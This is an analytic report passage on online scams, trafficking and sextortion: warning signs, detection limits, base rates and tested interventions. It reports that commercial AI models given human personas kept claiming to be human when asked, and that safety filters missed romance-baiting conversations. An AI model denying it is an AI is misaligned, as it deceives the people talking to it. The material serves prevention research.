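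OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release makes sense for scams, since they happen every day and a company can learn from them. But a company that can read conversations on its own service still can't see what happens to a victim once he boards a plane or opens the door. OpenAI could learn of a death through the safety incident reports it accepts from users, regulators and the press. Someone would first have to know that the death followed a scam and that the scammer had used ChatGPT, and police records seldom link deaths to scams.

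How a company classifies a scam also affects how it responds. An analyst who recognises lists of workers' debts and fines as possible signs of captivity has reason to alert the police or an anti-trafficking group, not just close the accounts as they would for any other fraud. Closing the accounts could hurt the workers who type the messages. Survivors told OHCHR that managers beat workers who missed their targets, and a team that suddenly lost its writing and translation tool might miss more of them. Nobody has documented closures causing this harm, and the risk would be a poor reason to leave the accounts open, but it is a strong reason to tell someone who can reach the site. Anthropic commits to notifying the authorities when it detects that a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation, but its rule against human trafficking contains no such commitment for adults.

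## Warning signs and how well they predict harm

To stop a scam before the victim travels, opens the door or harms themselves, someone has to recognise the danger. Lists of warning signs are easy to find, but most come from survivors, police or expert panels. Few come from studies that checked how often a sign correctly predicted harm.

### Signs on each route

Survivors have described false job offers in the most detail. In the accounts that OHCHR collected, recruiters moved the conversation to a private messaging app, demanded a quick decision, asked for official documents and arranged the flight. Honest employers do some of these things too. Other recruiters showed no obvious warning signs. Two people spent three to four months visiting the restaurant where a Vietnamese survivor worked, claiming to come from his home community, before offering him a job. Another recruiter introduced a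 man from Myanmar to her mother, who assured him that the pay was good.

Romance-baiting insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers encouraged promising targets to switch to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy. The switch begins to isolate the target and takes the conversation away from the original platform's safeguards.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Online Recruitment of Child Sex Trafficking Becoming Endemic* (2026) describes a typical sequence for recruiting children that starts in an online game. The trafficker befriends the child, suggests a private app, turns the child against their family and asks for sexual images, then uses promises and threats to push the child towards a meeting. The department doesn't say how many children who reach one stage go on to the next. It mentions one offender who pleaded guilty to using social media and AI to extort 68 minors,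 and who then trafficked at least five of them for sex. That is about one in 14, but one offender's case isn't enough to estimate a general rate.

The evidence on couriers and suicidal distress comes from police and child-protection bodies. The FBI has warned that scammers turn to cash pickups when a bank refuses a transfer, so an offer to send a courier after a refusal is a warning sign. NCMEC has seen chats in which children told a blackmailer that they meant to kill themselves. Such a message is a clear warning sign, but it comes very late.

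Threats against relatives appear in UNODC's *Indicators of trafficking in persons*, a teaching resource based on police investigations, and in a checklist from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

| Sign | Route | Source | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to private messaging | Job offers, romance baiting, grooming of children | OHCHR, Gressel and colleagues, Homeland Security | Survivor and insider accounts; agency analysis |
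| Secrecy or isolation from family | Staged kidnappings, grooming of children | FBI, Homeland Security | Police account; agency analysis |
| Urgency | Job offers | OHCHR | Survivor accounts and expert interviews |
| Travel paid for or arranged | Job offers | OHCHR, UNODC | Survivor accounts; expert list |
| Request for identity documents | Job offers | OHCHR | Survivor accounts |
| Proposal to meet | Grooming of children, dating-app kidnappings | Homeland Security, US consulate | Agency analysis; consular warning |
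| Offer to send a collector | Courier scams | FBI | Police warning |
| Threats that mention family | Captivity, coercion of children | UNODC, OSCE, NCMEC | Expert and survivor-informed lists; case reports |
| Talk of suicide | Sextortion | NCMEC | Chat records |

None of these signs, as described here, comes from a tested instrument. Gressel and colleagues monitored volunteers for distress during their seven-day trust experiment. Software searched the messages for words suggesting anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and staff reviewed the chats twice a day. No volunteer became distressed, so the experiment can't show whether the monitoring would have detected distress.

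### What the published indicators can and can't do

UNODC lists 36 general indicators of trafficking. Most of them, such as confiscated documents, punishment or unpaid wages, appear once exploitation has begun, and UNODC considers signs from this phase more reliable than earlier ones. For someone being trafficked to a scam compound, the most reliable signs therefore appear when the person is already inside.

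UNODC warns that no single indicator proves trafficking and recommends combining different types of indicator. It adds that traffickers learn which signs officials look for and change their behaviour, for example by letting victims carry their own documents.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) developed its widely used trafficking indicators through the Delphi method, a structured way of bringing experts to agreement. De Vries and Cockbain (2024) argue in *Governing through indicators* that this method treats every participant's expertise as equal and creates a false sense of consensus. Even real consensus wouldn't show how often a sign accompanies trafficking, or how often it appears where there is no trafficking. The ILO has a separate list of 11 indicators of forced labour. It kept all 11 when it revised its guidance in 2025, according to a blog post by the company Intertek, *The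 ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*.

The OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR, judged the common international frameworks "outdated and inconsistent" and asked two successive groups of survivor advisers to help write a new list of trafficking indicators to replace them. *Survivor-Informed Indicators for the Identification of Victims and Survivors of Trafficking* (2025) describes the questionnaires, focus groups and wider expert review used to develop the list. ODIHR calls part of this process validation, meaning that survivors and experts approved the list, not that anyone tested it on cases.

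The resulting checklist has 168 items but still fits scam compounds poorly. One item covers people forced to commit offences such as financial fraud. The 15 items on cyber-enabled trafficking deal mainly with sexual images and adverts, and none describes a false job offer. One of the general items, coming from an economically disadvantaged background, applies to a huge number of people who will never be trafficked. Meanwhile, ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by international agencies that work against trafficking, describes the people held in scam operations as often educated and digitally skilled.

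A sign is useful only if it is more common in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg, in *"Spotting the signs" of trafficking recruitment online*, looked for common indicators in 430 job adverts on a Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad. As de Vries and Cockbain report, 98.4% of the adverts, or 423, contained at least one UNODC indicator, most notably an offer of accommodation. The study couldn't establish which adverts, if any, came from traffickers. But a sign that appears in nearly every advert can't help a job-seeker choose between them. (Cockbain worked on both the study and the chapter, so they are not independent criticisms.)

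### A tool that researchers have tested

In *Validation of a screening tool for labor and sex trafficking*, Chisolm-Straker, Singer and colleagues (2021) developed RAFT, a tool with four yes-or-no questions about forced work, unsafe work, threats at work and payment for sex. In New York City and Fort Worth, Texas, 4,127 emergency patients answered these questions and then completed a longer interview that served as the standard for comparison. Most lists of warning signs have not been tested this way. The interview identified 48 people (1.2%) who had been trafficked at some point in their lives.

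| "Yes" answers required | Trafficked patients the tool caught | Other patients it correctly cleared | Flagged patients who had been trafficked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 92% | 72% | 4% |
| At least 2 | 77% | 91% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 38% | 98% | 20% |
| All 4 | 23% | 99% | 69% |

If one "yes" is enough to flag a patient, the tool misses few trafficked patients, but about 24 of every 25 people it flags have not been trafficked. If four are required, most flags are correct, but the tool misses 37 of the 48 trafficked patients. No setting avoids both problems, mainly because trafficking is rare among the patients.

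These results probably overstate the tool's accuracy because they include the New York patients whose answers helped the researchers choose the questions. In Fort Worth, the separate test site, counting a single "yes" as a positive result identified all 12 trafficked patients (95% confidence interval about 76% to 100%) but correctly cleared only 61% of the others. The researchers also took the short questions from the longer interview, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes a test of the longer interview that drew on more than 230 cases.

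RAFT also mainly identifies past trafficking. Of the 36 trafficked patients in New York, only three were being trafficked at the time. The tool can help a doctor discover that a patient has been trafficked, but the study didn't test whether it can predict trafficking when someone has just received a job offer.

A similar test for scam compounds would need a reliable record of who was trafficked, which official records don't provide. *Lost in Salvation*, an article on survivors of the online scam industry, reports that governments formally identify very few of them as trafficking victims, partly because forced criminality is less well understood than other forms of trafficking. In Laos, authorities recognised only 25 of 6,364 people as victims. A researcher who relied on those records would count correct warnings about the others as false alarms.

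### Signs that have lost their value

Poor grammar or a refusal to appear on video sometimes used to give scammers away. Both signs are weaker now that scam workers use ChatGPT and face-swapping software. A fluent message is no longer reassuring, though a clumsy one is still a reason for suspicion.

Asking the other person whether they are an AI may not help either. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and asked each model five such questions, 20 times each. In all 300 attempts, the model stayed in its human persona. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers suggest asking a chat partner to do a counting or spatial task that people find easier than AI does, though such tests go out of date as models improve.

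Some warning signs have become less reliable even without AI. Recruiters now offer believable salaries, yet unexpectedly high wages remain on the OSCE's 2025 checklist. A professional-looking investment site is little evidence of legitimacy, since one trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy costs a little over $200.

Warning signs that come from a scammer's lack of skill disappear when that skill becomes easy to acquire, but signs that come from steps the scam requires are harder to remove. A scam compound can't hold a recruit who doesn't travel there, and a courier can't collect gold without coming to the victim. Criminals can still disguise these steps, for example by presenting the journey as a holiday.

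Noticing a warning sign may not be enough to prevent harm. Some survivors told OHCHR that they had dismissed oddities such as an inflated salary or an employer who didn't ask for proof of education. One Chinese woman had to sign documents about trafficking risks when she applied for a passport, but she didn't read them.

### Why safety filters missed romance baiting

Software has a different problem, because it often processes one message at a time. To test whether AI companies' filters recognise romance baiting, Gressel and colleagues used an AI model to write 250 seven-day dialogues. The dialogues had 30 to 50 turns a day and covered only the contact and trust stages. Three experts on such scams checked a random 40% for realism. The researchers also generated tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats for comparison.

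Researchers ran every message in a set of romance-baiting dialogues through three content filters and counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of the dialogues, OpenAI's Moderation API 18.8% and Google's Perspective 1.6%. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so none of the filters had detected the scam. One filter had classified a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

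Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the shopping scams, in which scammers threaten people or press them to return money. The early stages of romance baiting contain no such messages. A scammer asks about someone's day, remembers the answer and offers sympathy, and each message is harmless on its own. OpenAI's filter and Perspective also missed every tax and shopping scam, because they are designed mainly to detect toxic language, not fraud.

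The length of the dialogues may explain many of the false alarms. A filter has 280 chances to make a mistake in a dialogue of 280 messages. If it wrongly flags one message in 1,350, it will wrongly flag about 19% of such dialogues, close to the result for OpenAI's filter.

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't send real victims' messages to outside companies, and real scams may contain clues that the synthetic ones lacked. None of the four sets was built around a job abroad or an invitation to meet, so the results don't show whether filters would notice those. The researchers propose software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. This would address the main weakness, but they haven't tested it.

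### The base-rate problem

Even a much better detector would struggle, because very few conversations end in physical harm. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true cases, is

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of conversations that escalate, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags.

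Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations escalate, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are right. Even if it caught all 100, only 1.0% would be right. For half its alarms to be right at the 90% catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

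The same detector's alarms are correct far more often if it examines only conversations in which someone proposes a meeting or a journey. Suppose there are 10,000 such conversations, including all 100 that escalate. The detector would then raise 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 48% of its alarms would be correct.

This improvement depends on generous assumptions. Ordinary dates and job offers look more like dangerous ones than small talk does, so the detector would probably make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless proposals instead of 1%, only 15% of its alarms would be correct. With RAFT's accuracy at one "yes" answer, about 3% would be.

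Some dangerous conversations contain no written proposal to meet. A blackmailed teenager may harm himself even though nobody suggested meeting, and a recruiter may extend the invitation by phone. If only 60 of the 100 escalating conversations included a written proposal, the detector would catch 54 and miss 46, and about 35% of its alarms would be correct. Catching the blackmail cases would require a separate detector for threats and suicidal messages.

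How accurate a warning system needs to be depends on what happens after it raises a flag. If half of its flags are correct, that may be enough to justify sending users a message asking whether they know the person they are about to meet, but not enough to justify an arrest.

### Who can see the signs

Organisations already detect many cases of forced labour in scam operations repeatedly, but each sees only part of a case, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The Indicators Are Familiar, the Visibility Is Not*, a summary of a briefing paper on the subject. In its examples, a platform may notice a recruiter, a bank may notice suspicious payments, and an immigration officer may meet someone without valid papers. An aid group may hear about the violence months later.

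A social media company can see a scam advert and the scammer's suggestion to move to another app, but usually not what follows. A bank can see an elderly customer withdraw a large sum or a family pay a recruiter's fee, but not the conversation that led to it. The Mekong Club's *Unmasking Scam Centers* (2026) lists red flags that financial, transport and communications firms can look for in account activity, network traffic and customer behaviour.

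An AI company can sometimes see warning signs from both the start and end of a recruit's journey. OpenAI could read the job adverts that the network near Poipet wrote with ChatGPT and the network's records of workers' debts and fines, but it couldn't see the journeys in between.

Border officers often see little that looks wrong when recruits travel. Many recruits have tourist visas, and two friends going abroad together don't look like trafficking victims. Several survivors told OHCHR that they felt safer because a friend or neighbour was making the same trip.

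Relatives know what is normal for the person, which no company does. Thongbue Wongbandue's wife, for example, knew that he no longer had friends in New York. This knowledge gives scammers good reason to demand that victims keep the contact secret from their families. But relatives can also be mistaken about an offer or complicit in it.

### The privacy cost of looking

Combining the fragments of information would make detection more accurate. ICAT wants platforms, telecoms companies, banks and transport firms to help identify victims, subject to conditions on privacy, data protection and victims' safety. Freedom Collaborative warns that sharing survivors' information can reveal who they are, expose them to retaliation or let others use it for purposes the survivors never agreed to.

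False alarms also reduce users' privacy. In the invented example, staff who reviewed every alarm from the broad detector would read about 111 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. With the narrower detector, they would read about one harmless conversation for each dangerous one, but software would still have to scan all 1,000,000 conversations to find the 10,000 that contain a proposal. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the company can't run this scan on its own servers, so it would have to run on users' phones.

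Flagging people based on warning signs harms some groups more than others. De Vries and Cockbain argue that popular lists of signs encourage the public to watch one another, with little thought for the harm to migrants, sex workers and people of colour. They add that automated searches can repeat these biases on a larger scale. Even a correct flag can hurt the person it is meant to protect, because identifying someone without legal residence as a possible victim can put them at risk of deportation.

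## Interventions that have been tested

Someone who recognises a scam in progress can warn the target, freeze a payment, call the police or stop a journey. Researchers have tested a few of these measures in randomised trials, and police agencies publish results for others, but almost all the results concern knowledge, online behaviour or money. The result closest to a physical outcome is the FBI's count of suicide referrals from Operation Level Up, which the bureau publishes without a comparison group.

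### Campaigns about scam compounds

OHCHR found that 15 of the 19 survivors it interviewed (79%) had not known that scam compounds existed before they were trapped in one. Because OHCHR interviewed only victims, this figure doesn't show whether publicity about the compounds would have protected them. Finding out would require comparing them with similar job-seekers who stayed out of the compounds. If 79% of those job-seekers had never heard of the compounds either, awareness made no difference. If only 40% had never heard of them, the odds of ending up in a compound would be more than five times as high for people who didn't know as for people who did.

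Some survivors had known of the risks beforehand, and their accounts suggest how a warning can fail. A Vietnamese man had heard rumours about compounds but thought they existed only abroad, and his job offer was inside Viet Nam. A more precise warning might have helped him, but it would not have helped a man from Myanmar who was unemployed and in hiding after joining the civil disobedience movement. He learned that the job involved scamming and took it anyway because he saw no other option.

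OHCHR concludes from interviews and behavioural science, not from a trial, that information campaigns alone are unlikely to change behaviour. It uses the COM-B model, in which people act only when they have the capability, the opportunity and the motivation. Telling job-seekers about the danger does not pay off their families' debts. OHCHR also lists habits of thought that weaken warnings, such as continuing with a plan because one has already paid for it. The Bangladeshi engineer whose family mortgaged its farm to pay the recruiter's fee would have found it much easier to act on a warning before the payment.

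OHCHR therefore recommends specific warnings from people whom job-seekers trust, such as survivors' groups, local health workers and the families of survivors. It says more research is needed on what the warnings should contain and who should deliver them. Even a good warning may not reach people on social media. Civil society groups complained to OHCHR that platforms had taken down accounts that warned communities about the scams, while traffickers continued to recruit on those platforms.

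### School lessons about grooming

In online grooming, an adult wins a child's trust over the internet to abuse the child sexually. Some sextortion starts the same way, so lessons about grooming might reduce sextortion too.

*A Preventive Intervention to Reduce Risk of Online Grooming Among Adolescents* (Calvete, Orue and Gámez-Guadix, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 856 pupils aged 11 to 17 in northern Spain to a 40-minute online lesson on either grooming or resilience. The grooming lesson included a video in which a 14-year-old girl goes to meet a supposed teenager, who turns out to be a man in his thirties and abuses her in a hotel room. Pupils wrote about the risks and what they would do themselves, so the lesson dealt directly with meeting in person.

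Over the next six months, pupils who had taken the grooming lesson reported fewer sexual interactions with adults who solicited them (p = 0.015). They also scored about two points higher on a ten-point test of knowledge about grooming. The effect on behaviour matters more, but it depends on few pupils. In the team's earlier research, 5.4% to 7.6% of adolescents had interacted sexually with an adult online, or about 46 to 65 people in a sample this size. The main result is also a single score averaging five kinds of behaviour, so it can't show whether fewer pupils went to meet an adult. Calvete and colleagues randomised pupils within classrooms, so those who took the grooming lesson may have told their classmates about it, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

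A larger trial in Brazil found no effect. In *Growing up without violence (GWV)*, Kiss, Leal and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 60 schools near Recife into two groups of 30. Teachers in one group received training and materials for lessons on sexual abuse and exploitation. About four months later, pupils in the two groups scored almost the same on a 12-point test of recognising abuse (adjusted difference 0.02 points, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.23). The groups also did not differ significantly in knowledge of online risks or in the share of pupils who would seek help after online abuse (79.9% in the programme's schools and 81.7% in the others).

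Pupils in the two trials probably received very different amounts of teaching, so the results are less contradictory than they seem. In Spain, each pupil took the lesson on a computer. In Brazil, an average of 1.7 teachers per participating school attended the training, and slow negotiations with the authorities cut the time for lessons from eight months to three. At the end, 26.5% of pupils in the programme's schools remembered ever taking part in a class on preventing abuse, compared with 27.1% in the other schools. The Brazilian result is good evidence that this way of delivering the programme didn't work. It is weaker evidence about the lessons themselves, although schools whose teachers used more of the material did no better.

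Kiss and colleagues also asked pupils about abuse they had experienced. Before the lessons began, 5.7% said someone had forced them to have sex at some point, and 3.4% said they had had sex for money or a gift in the previous six months. The researchers did not use these answers to test whether the programme reduced abuse.

A smaller study, *Safety.Net*, compared 120 pupils who took a school programme on internet risks with 45 who did not. The researchers concluded that the programme can be effective against grooming, but they called the findings preliminary. The groups also differed in age, with pupils in the last year of primary school making up 44% of the comparison group but only 22% of the programme group.

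### Safer routes for migrants and checks on recruiters

OHCHR wants governments to offer more safe routes to work abroad and to supervise recruitment agencies more closely. The argument is that job-seekers with a trustworthy route have less reason to accept a stranger's offer. OHCHR cites no evaluation of whether either measure keeps people out of scam compounds, but it gives figures that suggest how far licensing could reach.

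In a study of recruitment in Bangladesh, as many as 78% of migrants first heard about their job from an informal local agent. In a survey of 1,200 migrant workers in Thailand, slightly more than a fifth had come through an unregistered broker. Licensing would miss these agents and brokers unless the authorities also pursued people who work without a licence. OHCHR reports that some licensed firms have also recruited people into scam operations, and one Bangladeshi survivor had earlier lost money to licensed agents who sold him jobs that never materialised.

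Victims can also sue the agencies that recruited them. A man freed from KK Park in Myanmar in February 2025 won a case in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court against the agency that had promised him a customer service job in Thailand. Judgments like this give agencies a financial reason to check the employers they work with, but can do little against recruiters who have no registered business.

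Safe migration routes would also matter to survivors. About 70% of those OHCHR surveyed wanted to migrate again after returning home, often while still owing debts from the first journey. A useful measure of a migration scheme would be the number of returned survivors whom traffickers recruit again.

### A warning on a chat app

The largest randomised trial took place on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app where about 65% of users are teenagers. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) analyses the experiment, which the operator ran from February to June 2022. The operator divided all players into two groups. Every day, software ranked the players in each group by their risk of breaking the rules on sexual grooming and by their risk of being the victim of such a violation. Up to 200 high-risk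 players a day in one group received a warning, while players at equally high risk in the other group did not.

The message told players that they were using the app in a way similar to people who had run into trouble before. It reminded them not to share or ask for contact details, not to promise to meet in person and not to send pictures of themselves. The researchers then counted breaches that moderators had recorded, such as asking for a date, requesting sexual photos or making sexual remarks. The table gives the change among women and girls who received the warning, compared with those who did not:

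| Days after the warning | Breaches they committed | Breaches against them in direct messages | Breaches against them in avatar chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | −22% | −26% | −11% |
| 15–28 | −16% | −17% (not significant) | −11% |
| 29–56 | −11% | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| 57–84 | −14% | −18% (not significant) | −8% |

The researchers ran 42 significance tests on these outcomes, for men and women over seven periods. If the warning had done nothing, about two tests would have been significant by chance. Nine were, all showing fewer breaches among women, so the effect on women is probably real.

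Men's behaviour did not change significantly. Takano and colleagues suggest that more of the offenders are men and that an indirect warning was not enough to deter them. Women and girls who break the rules may instead be victims, such as a child manipulated into sending a sexual photo. The warning therefore seems to have worked mainly by making potential targets more careful. Women who received it also used the chats less at night, when most breaches happen. Someone whom a syndicate pays or forces to send messages would have even less reason than these men to stop after a reminder of the rules.

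Repeated warnings lost their effect. Women who received a second message committed fewer breaches for about four weeks, and a third message made no significant difference. It is unclear whether people had become used to the messages or whether those who received three were the hardest to influence. If banks and platforms show the same warning before every payment or chat with a stranger, it could also lose its effect.

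The software ranked players by whom they contacted and how often. It did not read their messages, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, so the method is relevant to services that cannot or should not read private conversations. Players who were warned used the app on as many days as players who were not, so the warnings caused the operator no measurable loss.

The trial comes closer than the school studies to measuring a move to in-person contact, because breaches included asking for a date. But the researchers did not report those requests separately, and moderators can't see whether two people met. A warning that works on the app's young users also may not work on an older man whom a supposed investor contacts on WhatsApp.

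### Job adverts and AI products

Platforms could also act on the first message a victim sees. OHCHR suggests that they verify job postings and flag suspicious recruitment patterns, but it reports no test of either measure. Based on the survivors' accounts, a rough estimate is that catching every fake advert could have stopped at most five to 12 of the 19 cases (26% to 63%). These are the five that began with a search on social media and perhaps some of the seven in which a trusted person passed the offer on. Such checks would seldom have helped the other seven people, whose recruiter was someone they already trusted.

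AI companies respond to scams mainly by banning accounts. The cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't show whether fewer people lost money or travelled to a scam compound after the bans.

Chatbots also reach potential victims, and the effect of their replies on these users would be easier to study. People may ask a chatbot whether a job offer or an online partner is genuine. A company could randomly vary its chatbot's replies and ask users a few weeks later what they did. One version, for instance, could suggest phoning the employer on a number the user has found independently.

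### Freezing payments and warning investors

The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain is a procedure for freezing money that a victim has already sent. When a complaint arrives quickly enough, FBI staff ask the receiving bank to hold the funds, and trace them to a second account if necessary. In 2025 they did this in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, they froze about 50% of the $65.4 million involved.

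The 3,900 incidents were about 0.4% of the complaints the FBI received that year, so the 58% applies to a small set of cases in which a freeze was still possible. Some banks might also have held the money without the FBI's request. But freezes can protect later victims. In March 2025, the FBI arranged to freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from an older person in Missouri. The account belonged to another scam victim, whom scammers had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. When an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account in April, the freeze had already alerted the account's bank, and the city's bank recalled the money.

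These figures cover freezes after a transfer, so they do not show whether a compulsory delay or a phone call from the bank beforehand works. A delay has the advantage of acting before the money moves, and it gives the victim time to talk to someone. A scammer who has coached the victim in what to say may still overcome both the delay and the call.

Operation Level Up works earlier, while victims are still sending money. The FBI estimates that notifying 3,780 people in 2025 saved them about $226 million, or roughly $59,800 each. Agents persuaded one man not to cash out $750,000 of retirement savings and stopped a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. In November, the Justice Department (2026) announced that the FBI's campaign against scam centres had directly warned more than 11,000 Americans and prevented over $690 million in losses, or about $62,700 per person.

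The two averages are very close. The victims may have had similar amounts left to lose, or the FBI may multiply the number of people by a typical loss. Either way, prevented losses depend on an estimate of what people would have done without the call. Comparing the later payments of people who were called with those of similar victims whom agents had not yet reached would give a firmer estimate.

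Agents also intervened when victims were thinking of suicide, and stayed in contact with them until local police arrived. This is the clearest example of an anti-scam measure acting directly on a physical danger. The FBI says only that this happened with "multiple victims", and it can't say how many would have died without help. Even if an agent's call triggered some of the crises, these victims would probably have discovered the loss eventually, perhaps alone and after sending more money.

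The money saved by blocking payments is a poor measure of victims' safety, because scammers may respond to a block by sending a courier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks block 10,000 transfers. If one victim in 1,000 would otherwise have seriously harmed themselves over the loss, the blocks spare 10 people. But if scammers then send couriers to 500 of the victims' homes and 1% of those visits end in an injury, five people are hurt. With 1,000 visits, the injuries would equal the self-harm prevented, even though the banks' figures would still show a success. Researchers evaluating payment blocks should therefore follow victims for several weeks and ask whether a courier came.

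### Police visits and couriers

A police officer who visits in person can speak to a victim whom a scammer has told not to trust their bank or family. The FBI's work with suicidal victims depended on such visits, but the bureau does not report their results separately. Takano and colleagues cite earlier research in which police visits to prolific offenders' homes made them less likely to offend. Frightened victims may react very differently, especially if they believe the police are part of a plot against them.

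Officers also need enough time to make a visit. The scam that led to Lo-Letha Toland-Hall's death took place within one morning, so police could have reached William Brock before she did only if he, a relative or the ride-hailing company had alerted them immediately. Investment scams last for weeks or months, which gives officers a much better chance of visiting in time.

The FBI's annual report doesn't record how many couriers police stopped or whether victims were safer afterwards. It does give figures for call centres, where the FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations in 2025. That year, complaints about tech support scams rose by 33% and those about criminals impersonating officials rose by 87%. The arrests may still have prevented scams, but these totals can't show whether complaints would have risen faster without them.

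Intercepting a courier at the victim's home is risky because the arrest happens at the door of someone who may already be terrified. A driver like Toland-Hall, who knows nothing about the scam, could also be hurt. Police would avoid both risks by meeting the courier away from the house, if they know the route.

### Airports and borders

Some countries have tried to keep their citizens out of scam compounds by restricting tourist visas or making it harder to leave. OHCHR reports that these barriers shifted trafficking to more dangerous routes, though it doesn't say how many people were affected. The restrictions don't remove the debt or unemployment that makes the job offers attractive, and recruiters who can't use an airport can use an unofficial border crossing.

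Whether a restriction reduces harm depends on two numbers. If it stops a share s of the journeys and multiplies the danger of the remaining ones by k, total harm changes by a factor of

(1 − s) × k

and falls only if this is less than 1. Suppose a restriction stops 30% of journeys and makes the others 50% more dangerous. The factor is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so harm rises by 5% although fewer people travel. Counting only the passengers whom officers turned back would make the same policy look effective.

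Screening at the airport can also fail because of corruption or forgery. One survivor's passport carried a restriction on leaving his country, yet someone ushered him through immigration at his home airport. When he landed, a border official led him to the recruiter. Extra questions would have made little difference, since his passport already showed that he should not leave. In another case, a recruiter forged an identity card with a new name and date of birth so that a child could travel alone.

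OHCHR recommends warnings that suit the place and the traveller and leave time to think, rather than general travel bans. A border agency could test this at little cost. On randomly chosen days, officers could ask passengers bound for high-risk areas to phone their employer's listed number before boarding, and the agency could record how many decided not to fly. It would also need to check later whether they left by another route.

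### Help for victims of blackmail

A victim of sextortion can be in danger within hours, so help has to be easy to find. A flier from the Office for Victims of Crime's *Crime Victim Services and Referral Information* (2026) lists the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and a separate Image Abuse Helpline. It does not report how many blackmailed teenagers use these services or what happens to those who do, and a crisis line can help only people who contact it.

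Health workers could ask patients about sextortion instead of waiting for them to bring it up. *Problematic and Harmful Social Media Use among Adolescents Receiving Intensive Psychiatric Care*, a 2024 study, recommends screening adolescents in such care for sextortion and other online abuse. It adds that reliable screening questions, and brief treatments for patients who say yes, must first be developed and tested. Screening in psychiatric care would miss many of the boys in NCMEC's records, most of whom had no known mental health condition before the blackmail.

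Image-removal services and deadlines address the threat itself. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The law should shorten the time an image stays visible, but this may not be enough to prevent a suicide. Riley Basford and Braden Markus both died within hours of the first threats, before a 48-hour deadline would have passed.

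Removal also happens only after publication, and many blackmailers rely on fear of publication without ever publishing the images. The law can help their victims only by making the threat less frightening. A boy who knows that platforms must take the picture down may feel less trapped and be more willing to tell a parent. Researchers could test this by teaching some pupils about removal and giving others a standard lesson, then asking both groups what they would do if someone threatened them.

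### Screening trafficked workers and not punishing them

People who leave scam compounds may go straight into another form of detention. Screening is meant to prevent this by identifying those whom traffickers forced to commit fraud. In Thailand, some survivors went through the National Referral Mechanism, the official system for recognising trafficking victims, and the authorities then lifted their immigration penalties. But OHCHR found that some officially recognised victims had to arrange and pay for their own journey home.

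Authorities fined other survivors for overstaying their visas or banned them from returning, in some cases after the survivors had helped prosecutors. This gives later survivors a reason not to testify. One man said that a police translator told him to write a statement that nobody had beaten or abused him in the compound. A researcher who relied on that statement would count him as unharmed.

In June 2025, the regional bloc ASEAN launched a guideline on the non-punishment principle. It directs member states to apply the principle even when trafficked people have committed serious crimes such as online fraud, and covers immigration and labour penalties as well as criminal charges. The guideline matters because most anti-trafficking laws in the region still don't name trafficking for forced criminality as an offence. OHCHR describes the guideline but doesn't evaluate it. Governments could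 measure its effect by comparing how many released workers they detained, and for how long, before and after June 2025.

OHCHR also recommends giving people urgent help whether or not an official has recognised them as trafficked. Even a tested screening tool such as RAFT makes many mistakes, and a missed case does less damage if shelter and medical care don't depend on the result.

Support after return can affect physical safety too. Survivors told OHCHR that recruiters had threatened them at home, and one Bangladeshi man's broker still lived in his community. A shelter or protection programme could record such threats and any later assaults, which would be a better measure of its value than the number of people served.

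### The size of a trial that could measure physical harm

Physical harm is rare enough that even a very effective measure may produce no visible difference in a small trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ is the share who come to harm without the measure and p₂ is the share who come to harm with it. The table shows the result for a measure that halves the risk:

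| Share harmed without the measure | Share harmed with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

The Brazilian trial had about 1,070 pupils in each group at the end. It would have needed more than 1,300 per group to detect a halving of the 3.4% rate of reported recent sex for money or gifts, and more still because it randomised whole schools. The Japanese trial enrolled over 24,000 high-risk users in four and a half months. A trial of that size could easily study outcomes that affect around 1% of users, but would need several times as many users to study outcomes that affect 0.1%.

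Researchers can run trials with fewer participants by measuring how many people travel, meet a stranger or let in a courier, since far more people do these things than are harmed by them. A trial could ask participants whether they had done any of them and what happened. This would be a better guide to physical danger than knowledge or money saved, although an intervention could in principle prevent many harmless meetings and miss the dangerous ones.

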